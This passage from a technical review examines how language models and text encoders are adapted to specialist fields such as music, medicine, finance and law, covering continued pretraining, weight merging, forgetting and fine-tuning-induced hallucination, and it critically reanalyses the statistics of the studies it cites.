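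Adding negations to captions may not teach the encoder much on its own, because the easiest way to reduce the contrastive loss is to ignore the extra words. An encoder that ignores "not pop" no longer treats the phrase as a request for pop, but it doesn't move pop songs further away either. To learn that, it would need hard non-matches, such as a recording with a guitar paired with a caption that includes "no guitar". If every negation in the training set were false, the encoder would learn to reject any caption containing "not", so it needs true negations too. Captions that swap two instruments' properties could similarly serve as hard non-matches for word order.

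Developers should check whether they need this training, since Cao's reweighting of the embedding's dimensions improved negation scores without it. A company that does train for negation should also test ordinary search, because most listeners would be worse off with a system that handles "no drums" but is worse at finding jazz.

To make an encoder less sensitive to wording, developers vary the training text. At each training step, Doh and colleagues picked a random number of a recording's tags, captions and metadata and joined them in random order, so that the encoder couldn't rely on one format. Epure and colleagues paired each sentence with up to three versions of the song's tag list, some of which included tags that the sentence didn't mention. Neither study trained a version without this variation, so neither shows how much it helped.

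Epure and colleagues' test with rewritten requests gives a rough idea of how sensitive a trained encoder remains to rewording. When requests replaced captions, the encoder's score on MusicCaps fell by 14.7 points. Word matching, which ignores phrasing, fell by 11.7 points, so its drop must come from words that Llama 3 changed or left out. Most of the encoder's drop probably has the same cause, with little of it due to the change from statement to request.

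Replacing labels with definitions has better evidence, from the triplet tests, though the encoders tested had not been trained on the definitions. A team that has written a definition for each tag can also use the tags and definitions as matching pairs in training. It should hold back some tags to test whether the encoder has learned to read definitions or has only memorised the ones it trained on.

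## Continued pretraining and fine-tuning of generative models

A developer has to train a generative model further to build knowledge of a field into the model itself. Continued pretraining usually takes billions of tokens of text from the field, while a few thousand examples can be enough for fine-tuning. Either kind of training overwrites some of what the parameters stored, so the model can lose general abilities as it gains specialised ones, which researchers call forgetting.

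Continued pretraining became a standard method after *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović et al., 2020) gave pretrained text encoders a second round of pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or reviews. This improved their results on eight classification tasks, even when labelled examples were scarce. The method is riskier for a generative model, because users also expect it to follow instructions. *ChatMusician* (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on about 4 billion tokens of music text and tunes in ABC notation, then fine-tuned it. The paper reported that the model beat Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on the team's own music theory test, but in later tests by other teams it often failed to follow the instructions.

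### From raw text to a usable model

The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Gather text from the field, either from a company's own archive or by running a classifier over a web corpus.
2. Clean it by removing markup, adverts, near-duplicates and any text that overlaps with the test questions.
3. Mix in general text, so that the model keeps practising what it could already do.
4. Train the model on next-word prediction, typically for one to four passes over the text.
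5. Restore its ability to follow instructions.
6. Test it on the field and on general tasks, and compare it with the model as released.

Cleaning can remove most of the text collected for training. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) collected 90.8 billion tokens from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow and kept 18.5 billion. They discarded about 516,000 documents that overlapped with their benchmark, which drew on the same websites. A model trained on those documents could have scored well by memorising the test.

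Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, measured the effect of mixing general text into the training data. They kept 14.6 million (8.5 billion tokens) of 21.7 million Swedish articles from the publisher Bonnier News and used them to further train a model with 3 billion parameters. As released, the model averaged 39.73 on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines and answering quiz questions. Training on the articles alone made it worse at these tasks, lowering its average to 36.98.

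They then replaced 30% of the training text with equal parts of code, English and general Swedish. The average rose to 41.48, although the model had seen fewer articles. A mixture with English and Swedish but no code scored 39.02, while mixtures with only one of the two scored about 40. Differences of a point are therefore probably noise, and the exact mixture matters less than these scores suggest.

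### Merging weights to restore instruction following

Training on articles and web pages teaches a model to continue a text, which is different from answering a request. Developers can fine-tune the model again on general instructions or, without further training, do simple arithmetic on its weights.

Borggren and colleagues used an instruct vector. Most open models come in a base version, fresh from pretraining, and an instruct version, which has had further training to follow requests. The difference between their weights is added to the adapted model:

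new weight = adapted + (instruct − base)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base version, 0.53 in the instruct version and 0.46 after training on news (invented figures). The new weight is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49.

Adding the instruct vector worked for models that Borggren and colleagues had adapted with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score on the newsroom tasks from 44.47 to 46.02. When they had trained all the weights instead, it lowered the score from 44.14 to 38.58. They suspect that LoRA helps because it moves the weights less. In the 3-billion-parameter model, full training had moved the weights more than twice as far as LoRA did, so a vector calculated for the base model may no longer have fitted.

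The publicly available instruct version scored 43.41 on the same tasks, so the whole project gained 2.6 points over it. Most of the gain was in factual knowledge. The quiz score rose from 57.76 to 66.95, and the score on a separate test of facts about Sweden rose from 25.21 to 38.56. The headline score rose only from 29.28 to 29.76, so a newsroom that mainly wants headlines would have gained almost nothing.

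Another method starts from the instruct version, trains it on the field's text and then merges the result with the original. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this for German medicine with spherical interpolation:

merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) × a + sin(tθ) × b] / sin θ

Here a is the original weights, b is the weights after training, and θ is the angle between them when both are treated as vectors. The setting t runs from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the trained one. When θ is small, the formula is almost the same as the plain weighted average (1 − t)a + tb. Doll and colleagues varied t by layer and by type of weight, so some parts of the merged model are mostly original and others mostly trained.

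Merging restored most of the general performance lost in medical training. On a German version of a school mathematics test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.2% as released, 57.9% after training and 72.2% after merging. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 78.8% to 72.0%, then recovered to 76.2%. On average across five general benchmarks, all eight merged models did at least as well as the originals.

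### A music model trained on 40 billion tokens

MuCPT is the largest published attempt to add musical facts by continued pretraining. Tian and colleagues combined the 20 billion tokens they had filtered from the Matrix collection with another 20 billion from articles on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform. They found the articles by searching for about ten million popular song titles. They then mixed in general web text and trained Qwen2.5 models for two passes over the data on 256 graphics processors.

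Web articles contain a lot of noise. One example in the paper is a short article about Shakira's "Try Everything" that ends by asking readers to scan a QR code. To give such passages less influence, the team first trained a small reference model on clean encyclopaedia text about singers and songs. The loss for each music token is then

L = α × [−ln p(x)] / [−ln p_ref(x)]

- x is the token that actually comes next in the text.
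- p(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that token, so −ln p(x) is the ordinary next-word loss.
- p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. If the token surprises the reference model, −ln p_ref(x) is large and the loss shrinks.
- α is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The minus sign in the paper's printed formula must be a mistake, since it would make the loss negative. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Shakira" after "a song performed by Colombian singer", and 0.01 to "scan" in the advert. The two denominators are 0.69 and 4.61, so an error on "Shakira" counts almost seven times as much as an error on "scan". The loss for general text is unchanged.

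The method beat plain next-word training on MusicSimpleQA, the team's test of 500 short factual questions, by 8.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are two to three standard errors, so they are probably real. A drawback for specialists is that the formula reduces the weight of text to which the reference model gives a low probability. This can include adverts, but also true facts that the model has never seen, such as the name of an obscure session musician.

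The table gives the main results on MusicSimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, as released | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after music training | 77.6 |

The rise from 36.0% to 77.6% is about fifteen standard errors, so there is no doubt that the training added musical facts. Tian and colleagues also claim that their model surpasses much larger ones. It did beat GPT-4o and Qwen3 by about ten points, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3 is 2.2 points, or 11 questions out of 500. The standard error of that gap is

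√(0.776 × 0.224 / 500 + 0.754 × 0.246 / 500) ≈ 2.7 points,

so the two models are level as far as this test can show.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the questions and marked the answers. It may have given higher marks to answers phrased like its own, which would understate the music model's ability, but a person would have to mark a sample to find out. All three comparison models were released before the paper came out in November 2025, and larger models have improved a great deal since. The paper's claim was about those three models and may not hold against newer ones.

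The test questions also came from the same kind of text that the reference model was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them from encyclopaedia entries on singers (one is about where the Taiwanese star Jay Chou comes from), and 300 of the 500 concern currently popular artists. The paper doesn't mention removing the source pages from the training data. Since the answers were in an encyclopaedia, a small model that could search it might have done as well, as small models with retrieval did on the ArtistMus questions.

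### Why some fields gain more than others

The type of training text made a large difference. Tian and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7 billion tokens from one of three sources. It scored 29.0% after training on film and entertainment text, 36.6% after music pages from the open web, and 45.8% after the WeChat music articles. The WeChat articles match the test best, and a Qwen model's original training data probably included less of them than of the open web.

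Peña and Herbold found the opposite in software engineering. They continued the pretraining of encoders and generative models with 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters on text that developers write around code, such as bug reports and forum posts. The gains on tests of understanding such text were small, mostly inconclusive, and smallest for the most recent models. General language understanding hardly changed. Models trained from scratch on the same text did worse on both, except for small models with a large token budget.

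The difference probably comes partly from the models' earlier training data. GitHub and Stack Overflow are public, and developers have trained language models on them for years, so twenty billion more tokens of similar text add little.

The effect of adapting a model also depends on the task. Peña and Herbold measured how well models understood developers' texts, not their recall of facts. In the Swedish study, continued pretraining improved writing and factual recall, but slightly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on classifying articles by topic and identifying the main people and places. Gururangan and colleagues did find gains on classification, but the models of 2020 had much less general training, so they had more to learn from text in the field.

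These results suggest that a music company's own archive, if it has one, is the most useful text to train on. Reviews and encyclopaedia pages that anyone can download are probably already in the model's training data.

### Teaching a model to connect notes with words

A model can read about walking basses without ever learning what one looks like as a list of notes. Bradshaw and colleagues, who built the PianoBench test, tried to teach this link with instructional piano videos. They collected 138,212 videos, turned the speech into a transcript and the playing into MIDI-text, and called the result PianoTalk. Then they continued the pretraining of Qwen 3.5 9B, the base version, in three ways:

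- on the teachers' speech alone (169 million tokens)
- on the speech and the notes in separate documents (about 3 billion tokens)
- on the same speech and notes interleaved in the order in which they occurred in the lesson

All the models, including one that skipped this stage, then received the same fine-tuning on 50,000 general examples that contained no music. The table gives their percentage accuracy on PianoBench's 250 questions.

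| Training | No music | MIDI-text |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Speech only | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| Speech and notes, separate | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Speech and notes, interleaved | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| Official instruct version | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Official instruct version, reasoning step by step | 43.6 | 70.0 |

Only the interleaved text helped. The rise from 42.8% to 56.0% is about three standard errors, while the model trained on separate documents did no better with the notes than without them. This is probably because next-word prediction trains a model to use whatever came just before. If a teacher says "here is a waltz accompaniment" and the notes follow, the words help to predict the notes. When the speech and the notes are in separate documents, the model has nothing to link them, however many tokens it trains on.

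Switching on reasoning in the official instruct version, which had not been trained on these lessons, helped more than training on 3 billion tokens of them. Even without reasoning, the interleaved model led the official version by only 6 points, or about 1.3 standard errors.

Bradshaw and colleagues did not test whether combining the two methods gives a larger gain than either alone, because their fine-tuning contained no examples of step-by-step reasoning. If it does, the lessons would be useful to everyone who trains music models. If not, they are mainly useful for products that must answer before the model has time to reason. The questions also come from the same kind of video as the training text, although from different channels, so the gain on other music might be smaller.

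### Sounding expert before being expert

A model picks up a field's way of talking early in training and may acquire the field's knowledge later. Doll and colleagues tracked both in German medicine. They trained eight Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text and saved 18 versions of each during training. They merged every version with its original model before testing it.

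They measured knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. To measure the quality of written answers, they gave each version 216 medical prompts and had GPT-5-mini compare its answers with those of the original model. Both scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the team fitted the same curve to each:

y = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

The starting score is y₀, the final level is A, x is the number of training tokens, and τ sets how fast the curve rises. The model has made 90% of its gain when e^(−x/τ) = 0.1, or x = τ ln 10 ≈ 2.3τ.

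The median model reached 90% of its gain in preference after 1.7 billion tokens and 90% of its gain in knowledge after 3.5 billion. With those medians, a model that stopped at 1.7 billion tokens would have made about two thirds of its eventual gain in knowledge, compared with 90% of its gain in the judge's preference ratings.

The evidence that preference levels off before knowledge is only suggestive. The knowledge curves of two models were too noisy to fit, so six models could be compared directly. Preference levelled off first in five of the six (p = 0.06), and the median gap was 1.5 billion tokens (95% interval −0.3 to 3.9 billion).

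Other measurements gave similar results. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the answers' helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings of their factuality kept improving until the end of training. The mix of words in the answers, which can be measured without a judge, also settled early, after about 1.9 billion tokens. No doctors rated the answers, and GPT-5-mini can only recognise errors within its own knowledge.

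The same could easily happen with a music model. After training on enough reviews, it might describe an album's "shimmering production" fluently and still name the wrong producer. A team that judges progress by asking colleagues which answers they prefer could stop training too early, so it should also run a factual test.

Doll and colleagues also compared adapted models with unadapted models of the next larger size. In the table, a score of 0.5 means that the judge favoured both models' answers equally.

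| Smaller model | Larger model, as released | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The adapted 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched a model twice its size. Training it took about 250 GPU-hours (31 hours on eight H100s), which is modest for a hospital that can't run the larger model on its own hardware. But the other two remained well behind, so a team that could run a larger model would have done better to use that.

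These preference scores mostly reward style. On the multiple-choice questions, the adapted 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models reached more than 92.5% of the accuracy of the next size up. On a German version of HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria, only two of the eight models improved. One was the adapted 7-billion-parameter model, which rose from about 0.155 to 0.18. Adaptation made it sound much more like the larger model but only slightly improved its answers by the physicians' criteria.

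### The cost in general knowledge

Results differ widely on how much a model forgets. The table gives percentage scores on general tests before and after training. The tests differ, so the size of the change in each row matters more than the scores themselves.

| Study | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Music text with general text mixed in | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| Doll and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Medical text, then merging | 66.1 | 67.1 |
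| Borggren and colleagues | News with general text mixed in, LoRA | 58.7 | 57.4 |
| Borggren and colleagues | The same, all weights trained | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Tunes in ABC notation | 59 | 27 to 33 |

Tian and colleagues describe their loss of accuracy as small. On this test, a Chinese exam collection, the error rate rose by about a sixth, from 13.5% to 15.8%. Doubling the score on music facts is worth that loss, provided that users mostly ask about music.

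The last row comes from Kumar, Karystinaios and colleagues' *How Far Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?* (2026). They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to continue tunes in ABC notation and answer questions about them. They trained some versions with ordinary supervised training and others with preference training, which pushes the model towards an original tune and away from a copy that a program had corrupted by changing the key, swapping notes and removing bars.

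All the versions fell to between 27% and 33% on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25%, and ChatMusician, included for comparison, scored 24%. Around 100,000 examples seem too few to erase nearly everything the model knew about law and history, so it probably lost much of its ability to answer that kind of question, but the effect for a user is the same. The training set was all music, and the researchers suggest mixing in other data and training more cautiously.

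The training made the model better at predicting music. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower scores being better and 1 the best possible. On one collection of short tunes, supervised training lowered it from 28.2 to 9.3. But a second measure, the distance between the overall styles of generated and real music, often gave conflicting results. On the short music-understanding set, perplexity improved from 693.9 to 36.3 while the distance from real music grew from 66.5 to 362.1. Nobody listened to the output, so the study doesn't show whether the tunes became better.

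The starting model is also in some doubt. Kumar and colleagues describe it as an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1, but cite a report on a version tuned for cybersecurity. If they used that version, it had already been specialised once before the music training began.

### Whether new facts make a model invent more

Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers to teach it facts may also teach it to make things up, because each new fact trains it to give a confident answer that it had no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2 model.

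The researchers first tested which facts the model knew. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer under each of ten prompts, plus 16 random samples per prompt, for 170 answers in total. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on other questions.

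The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, but once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. The results fitted a simple formula well (it accounts for 86% of the variation):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, stopping when the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8%. Training until the model has learned everything gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%.

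Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it did not know until it had learned them all. Its accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the damage. The best single kind of training example was a fact that the model got right only some of the time. Fine-tuning seems to be better at improving recall than at adding facts, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that large models often store facts they fail to recall.

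Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the overall share of new facts matters less than whether all the facts in a category are new. They invented 3,000 people with birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities, and taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one category, such as universities, covered only people it had not learned about. This cut its accuracy on that category by more than half for the people it did know. The drop was considerably smaller when the category also included some people it knew.

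The errors also spread to other tasks, mainly through similar wording. After training on unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on a task with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues traced this to the model paying less attention to the name in the question and more to the words around it.

If a music service fine-tuned a model only on questions about obscure records, such as "Which label released this album?", the model could learn to answer such questions with a plausible label, and start giving wrong labels for famous albums too. Dang and colleagues propose ending the training with facts the model already knows. When the last 20% of the examples were known facts, the model did almost as well as one trained on known facts throughout. Shuffling the same examples worked less well.

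*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains these hallucinations as a form of forgetting, in which new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. It proposes self-distillation, which penalises the model during training for drifting from its earlier predictions. When the aim is only to teach a task or a format, freezing some parameters also reduces hallucinations without lowering performance on the task.

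This research seems to conflict with the success of MuCPT, which taught a model many new facts by further training. Repetition probably explains the difference. A fine-tuning set typically states a fact once, as one question with one answer, while a corpus of articles states it many times in different words. Dang and colleagues rewrote each biography up to 50 times to teach it in the first place. When MUST-RAG fine-tuned Llama on 8,000 questions and answers, Llama's score on facts barely changed.

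MuCPT may have had some of the same side effects, which its net score would not show. Qwen2.5 answered 36% of the questions correctly before the music training, but Tian and colleagues don't report how many of those it got wrong afterwards. Any team that trains a model on new facts can easily check this by rerunning the questions that the released model answered correctly.

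## Deciding whether adaptation is required

A team that finds a gap in a model's knowledge can adapt the model or switch to a better general-purpose one. Researchers disagree about how often switching is enough. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) argues that general models still need adapting to financial language, but warns that adaptation may get harder as base models improve. Supporters of adaptation point to rare terms, private or new facts, and companies that can only run small models.

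Whether adaptation seems necessary depends heavily on which general model a test uses for comparison. A specialised model can beat the model it was made from and still lose to the next general model that comes out.

### A field-trained encoder against a newer general one

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested the question on conflict research, where political scientists sort reports of attacks into types. Meher compared ConfliBERT, a text encoder pretrained on news, policy documents and academic articles about armed conflict, with ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder from late 2024.

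Meher expected ModernBERT to do well because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many as the original BERT's 3.3 billion. A collection that large must contain a lot of conflict reporting, so ModernBERT should already know much of the vocabulary that ConfliBERT's developers set out to teach their model. The same reasoning applies to music. If 0.4% of ModernBERT's training text concerned music, as in the Matrix collection that Tian and colleagues filtered, it would have seen 8 billion tokens about music, more than twice BERT's entire training text. The argument is weaker for terms that are rare in every collection.

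The test used the Global Terrorism Database, which describes more than 200,000 attacks and assigns each to one or more of nine types. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on 170,623 attacks from before 2017 and tested it on 37,709 later ones. This took about four hours on one graphics card and cost $5 to $15. A prediction counted as correct only if the model got all nine yes-or-no labels right. ModernBERT scored 75.46%, compared with 79.34% for ConfliBERT, which had also trained on the labelled attacks.

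The table gives the F1 score for each type.

| Attack type | Training examples | Share of test labels | ConfliBERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 83,710 | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Armed assault | 43,425 | 25.5% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Assassination | 18,575 | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Attack on a facility | 11,111 | 10.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 10,789 | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Unknown | 6,485 | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
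| Hostage-taking in a barricaded place | 948 | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Unarmed assault | 938 | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Hijacking | 613 | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The largest gaps are in the three rarest types, which make up 1.7% of the labels. Meher concludes that the gap between the models comes almost entirely from these types, and that pretraining on the field's text helps most where labelled examples are scarce.

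That is true of the F1 scores but not of the 3.9-point gap in accuracy. ConfliBERT found 191 more cases of the three rare types than ModernBERT, which can explain at most 0.5 points of the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from wrong labels. Judging by the precision figures, ModernBERT attached about 8,000 labels that did not apply, and ConfliBERT about 5,300. Meher's training settings may have contributed, because they multiplied the penalty for missing a label by 2 to 278, which makes a model more likely to add labels.

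Assassination also doesn't fit the explanation. ModernBERT had 18,575 examples to learn from and still scored 0.13 lower. It mistook assassinations for armed assaults more than twice as often as ConfliBERT did, probably because reports of both tend to describe gunmen opening fire.

Meher also reports a large lead for ConfliBERT, averaging 0.146 over the nine types, on AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate positive from negative cases across all thresholds. But Meher seems to have calculated AUC differently for the two models. ModernBERT found 26% of hijackings with almost no false alarms, so its yes-or-no answers alone would give an AUC of (0.26 + 1) / 2 = 0.63, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation for ConfliBERT gives 0.82, but the reported figure is 0.89. The AUC comparison therefore probably exaggerates the gap.

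It is also hard to say how much the conflict text contributed, because Meher took ConfliBERT's scores from published results instead of rerunning the model, and the two encoders differ in design as well as training text. Continuing ModernBERT's pretraining on conflict text would be a cleaner test.

Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, adapted ModernBERT to law using 8.3 million US court opinions. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.5% at sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject, and from 74.8% to 76.1% at identifying what a court had decided. In a search for the passage that a court went on to cite, recall@10 rose from 70.6% to 71.5%. These gains of one to two points are similar to those from adapting the original BERT to law. Adaptation therefore still helped even though ModernBERT was trained on far more text than the original BERT, but its developers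 did not publish what that text contained.

An encoder pretrained from scratch on the same opinions did no better at classification than an adapted ModernBERT. It sometimes did better on search, which Stammbach and Henderson attribute to its specialised vocabulary. Adaptation made ModernBERT worse at recalling terms from the European Court of Human Rights.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Meher also gave 2,000 of the attacks to six generative models, with a list of the nine types but no definitions or examples. Gemini 3 Flash got 65.85% right, Claude Haiku 4.5 60.95% and DeepSeek V3.2 56.45%. The three models that ran on Meher's own computer scored between 31% and 52%. On the same attacks, fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 75.80% and ConfliBERT 79.70%.

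Gemini matched the fine-tuned encoders on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95. The commercial models did worst on the type called "Unknown", with F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.09, while the encoders scored above 0.6. A model can't tell from a report when the database's staff give up on choosing a type. It has to learn that convention from a written rule or labelled examples.

The test measures how well cheap models do with a bare prompt. Meher did not try the largest commercial models, or add definitions or solved examples to the prompt, and either change might have narrowed the gap.

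### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan et al., 2023) compared the model's published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training, and of small models trained for each task. The table gives F1 scores, except for the last row, which gives accuracy.

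| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about particular companies or topics | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Type of price news in headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in contracts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about financial tables, in conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. On that task GPT-NeoX, an older general model with 20 billion parameters, did as well as BloombergGPT, with a score of 61.0, so financial training doesn't seem to explain BloombergGPT's lead over GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 won on the other tasks because it is larger.

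The small models, however, clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names, and also beat it at identifying how two entities are related (56.3 against 46.9). Training on a particular task worked better than general training on the field's text. A simple model trained on similar financial agreements was best at finding names, while the same type of model trained on general text scored 17.2.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models and found the same pattern. The team collected 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, and used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors, such as a growth figure that contradicts a later table. Each model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the kind of error.

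| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fin-R1, trained for finance | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general | 9.9 |
| Dianjin-R1 7B, made from Qwen2.5 7B and trained for finance | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, general | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, general | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o, general | 48.3 |
| People | 63.6 |

Dianjin-R1, which was trained on finance, outperformed its base model, but Qwen3 8B, a newer generation of that base model at nearly the same size, scored two and a half times as high. Much of Qwen3's advantage came from reasoning before answering, since Qwen3 8B scored only 17.4 without it. He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines how much specialised training can achieve. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on the error-finding task itself, which raised its F1 by 10.7 points.

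GPT-4o's score may be too high, since it wrote the errors and helped filter them. The strongest model in the test was already old in 2026, so the results don't show whether a current leading model would need the extra training.

### Medicine

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were made from. Earlier papers had often compared a medical model with a smaller general model or one it was not made from, or had written the prompt to suit the medical model. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of wording and solved examples. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the medical model won.

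| Questions | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

Some of the losses came from the answer format. When the researchers forced every model to choose an option letter, losses on the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose to 16.9%, though most comparisons were still ties. After both models in a pair were fine-tuned on the test's kind of question, the medical models kept an average lead of 1.6% on medical knowledge and had no lead on clinical notes.

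Two medical models won 75.0% and 87.5% of their comparisons on clinical notes when given no examples. Both started from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their medical training data included conversations. Jeong and colleagues point out that the models may have improved by learning to answer questions, which any instruction training would have taught them.

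Most of the medical models had trained on public research papers, which the makers of general models could also use. Doll and colleagues' German clinical models, covered in the previous section, gained knowledge from further training, so the result may not hold for languages and kinds of text that are less common in general models' training data.

In June 2026, two studies of much newer models reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to Spichak, the general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, which three AI models marked, and on 100 real clinical questions, which physicians marked.

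Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

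The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence users, and they report that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Each kind of system therefore won on questions from users of that kind of system. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence still led on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, but by less (+14.1).

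Both studies have drawn objections. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted finished. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The team stands by its results and says it disclosed its relevant interests.

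Even if OpenEvidence is better, the result doesn't show that a hospital should train a model. Feng and colleagues attribute its advantage to "targeted engineering and customization", but their study can't separate the effects of training, search and presentation. They gave the general models web search but little clinical prompting, so a hospital could try a better prompt and a curated set of guidelines first.

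### Law

In law, the best evidence for a small specialised model comes from its maker. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the legal software company Onit fine-tuned a model, Olava Extract, to pull 26 kinds of item out of contracts, such as the notice period and the governing law. A leading general model labelled the training data. For the test, lawyers labelled 24 new contracts, which contained 508 of these items.

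| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.874 | $0.018 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.860 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.817 | 0.777 | 0.862 | $0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.779 | 0.686 | 0.902 | $0.262 |

Olava leads Gemini by 0.022. With 508 items, that is about one standard error if the two models' mistakes are independent, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The general models also received no worked examples, and the marking sometimes required an exact match with the expected wording, which favours a model trained on the output format. The evidence supports the claim that Olava is about as accurate as the leading general models of early 2026 at this task.

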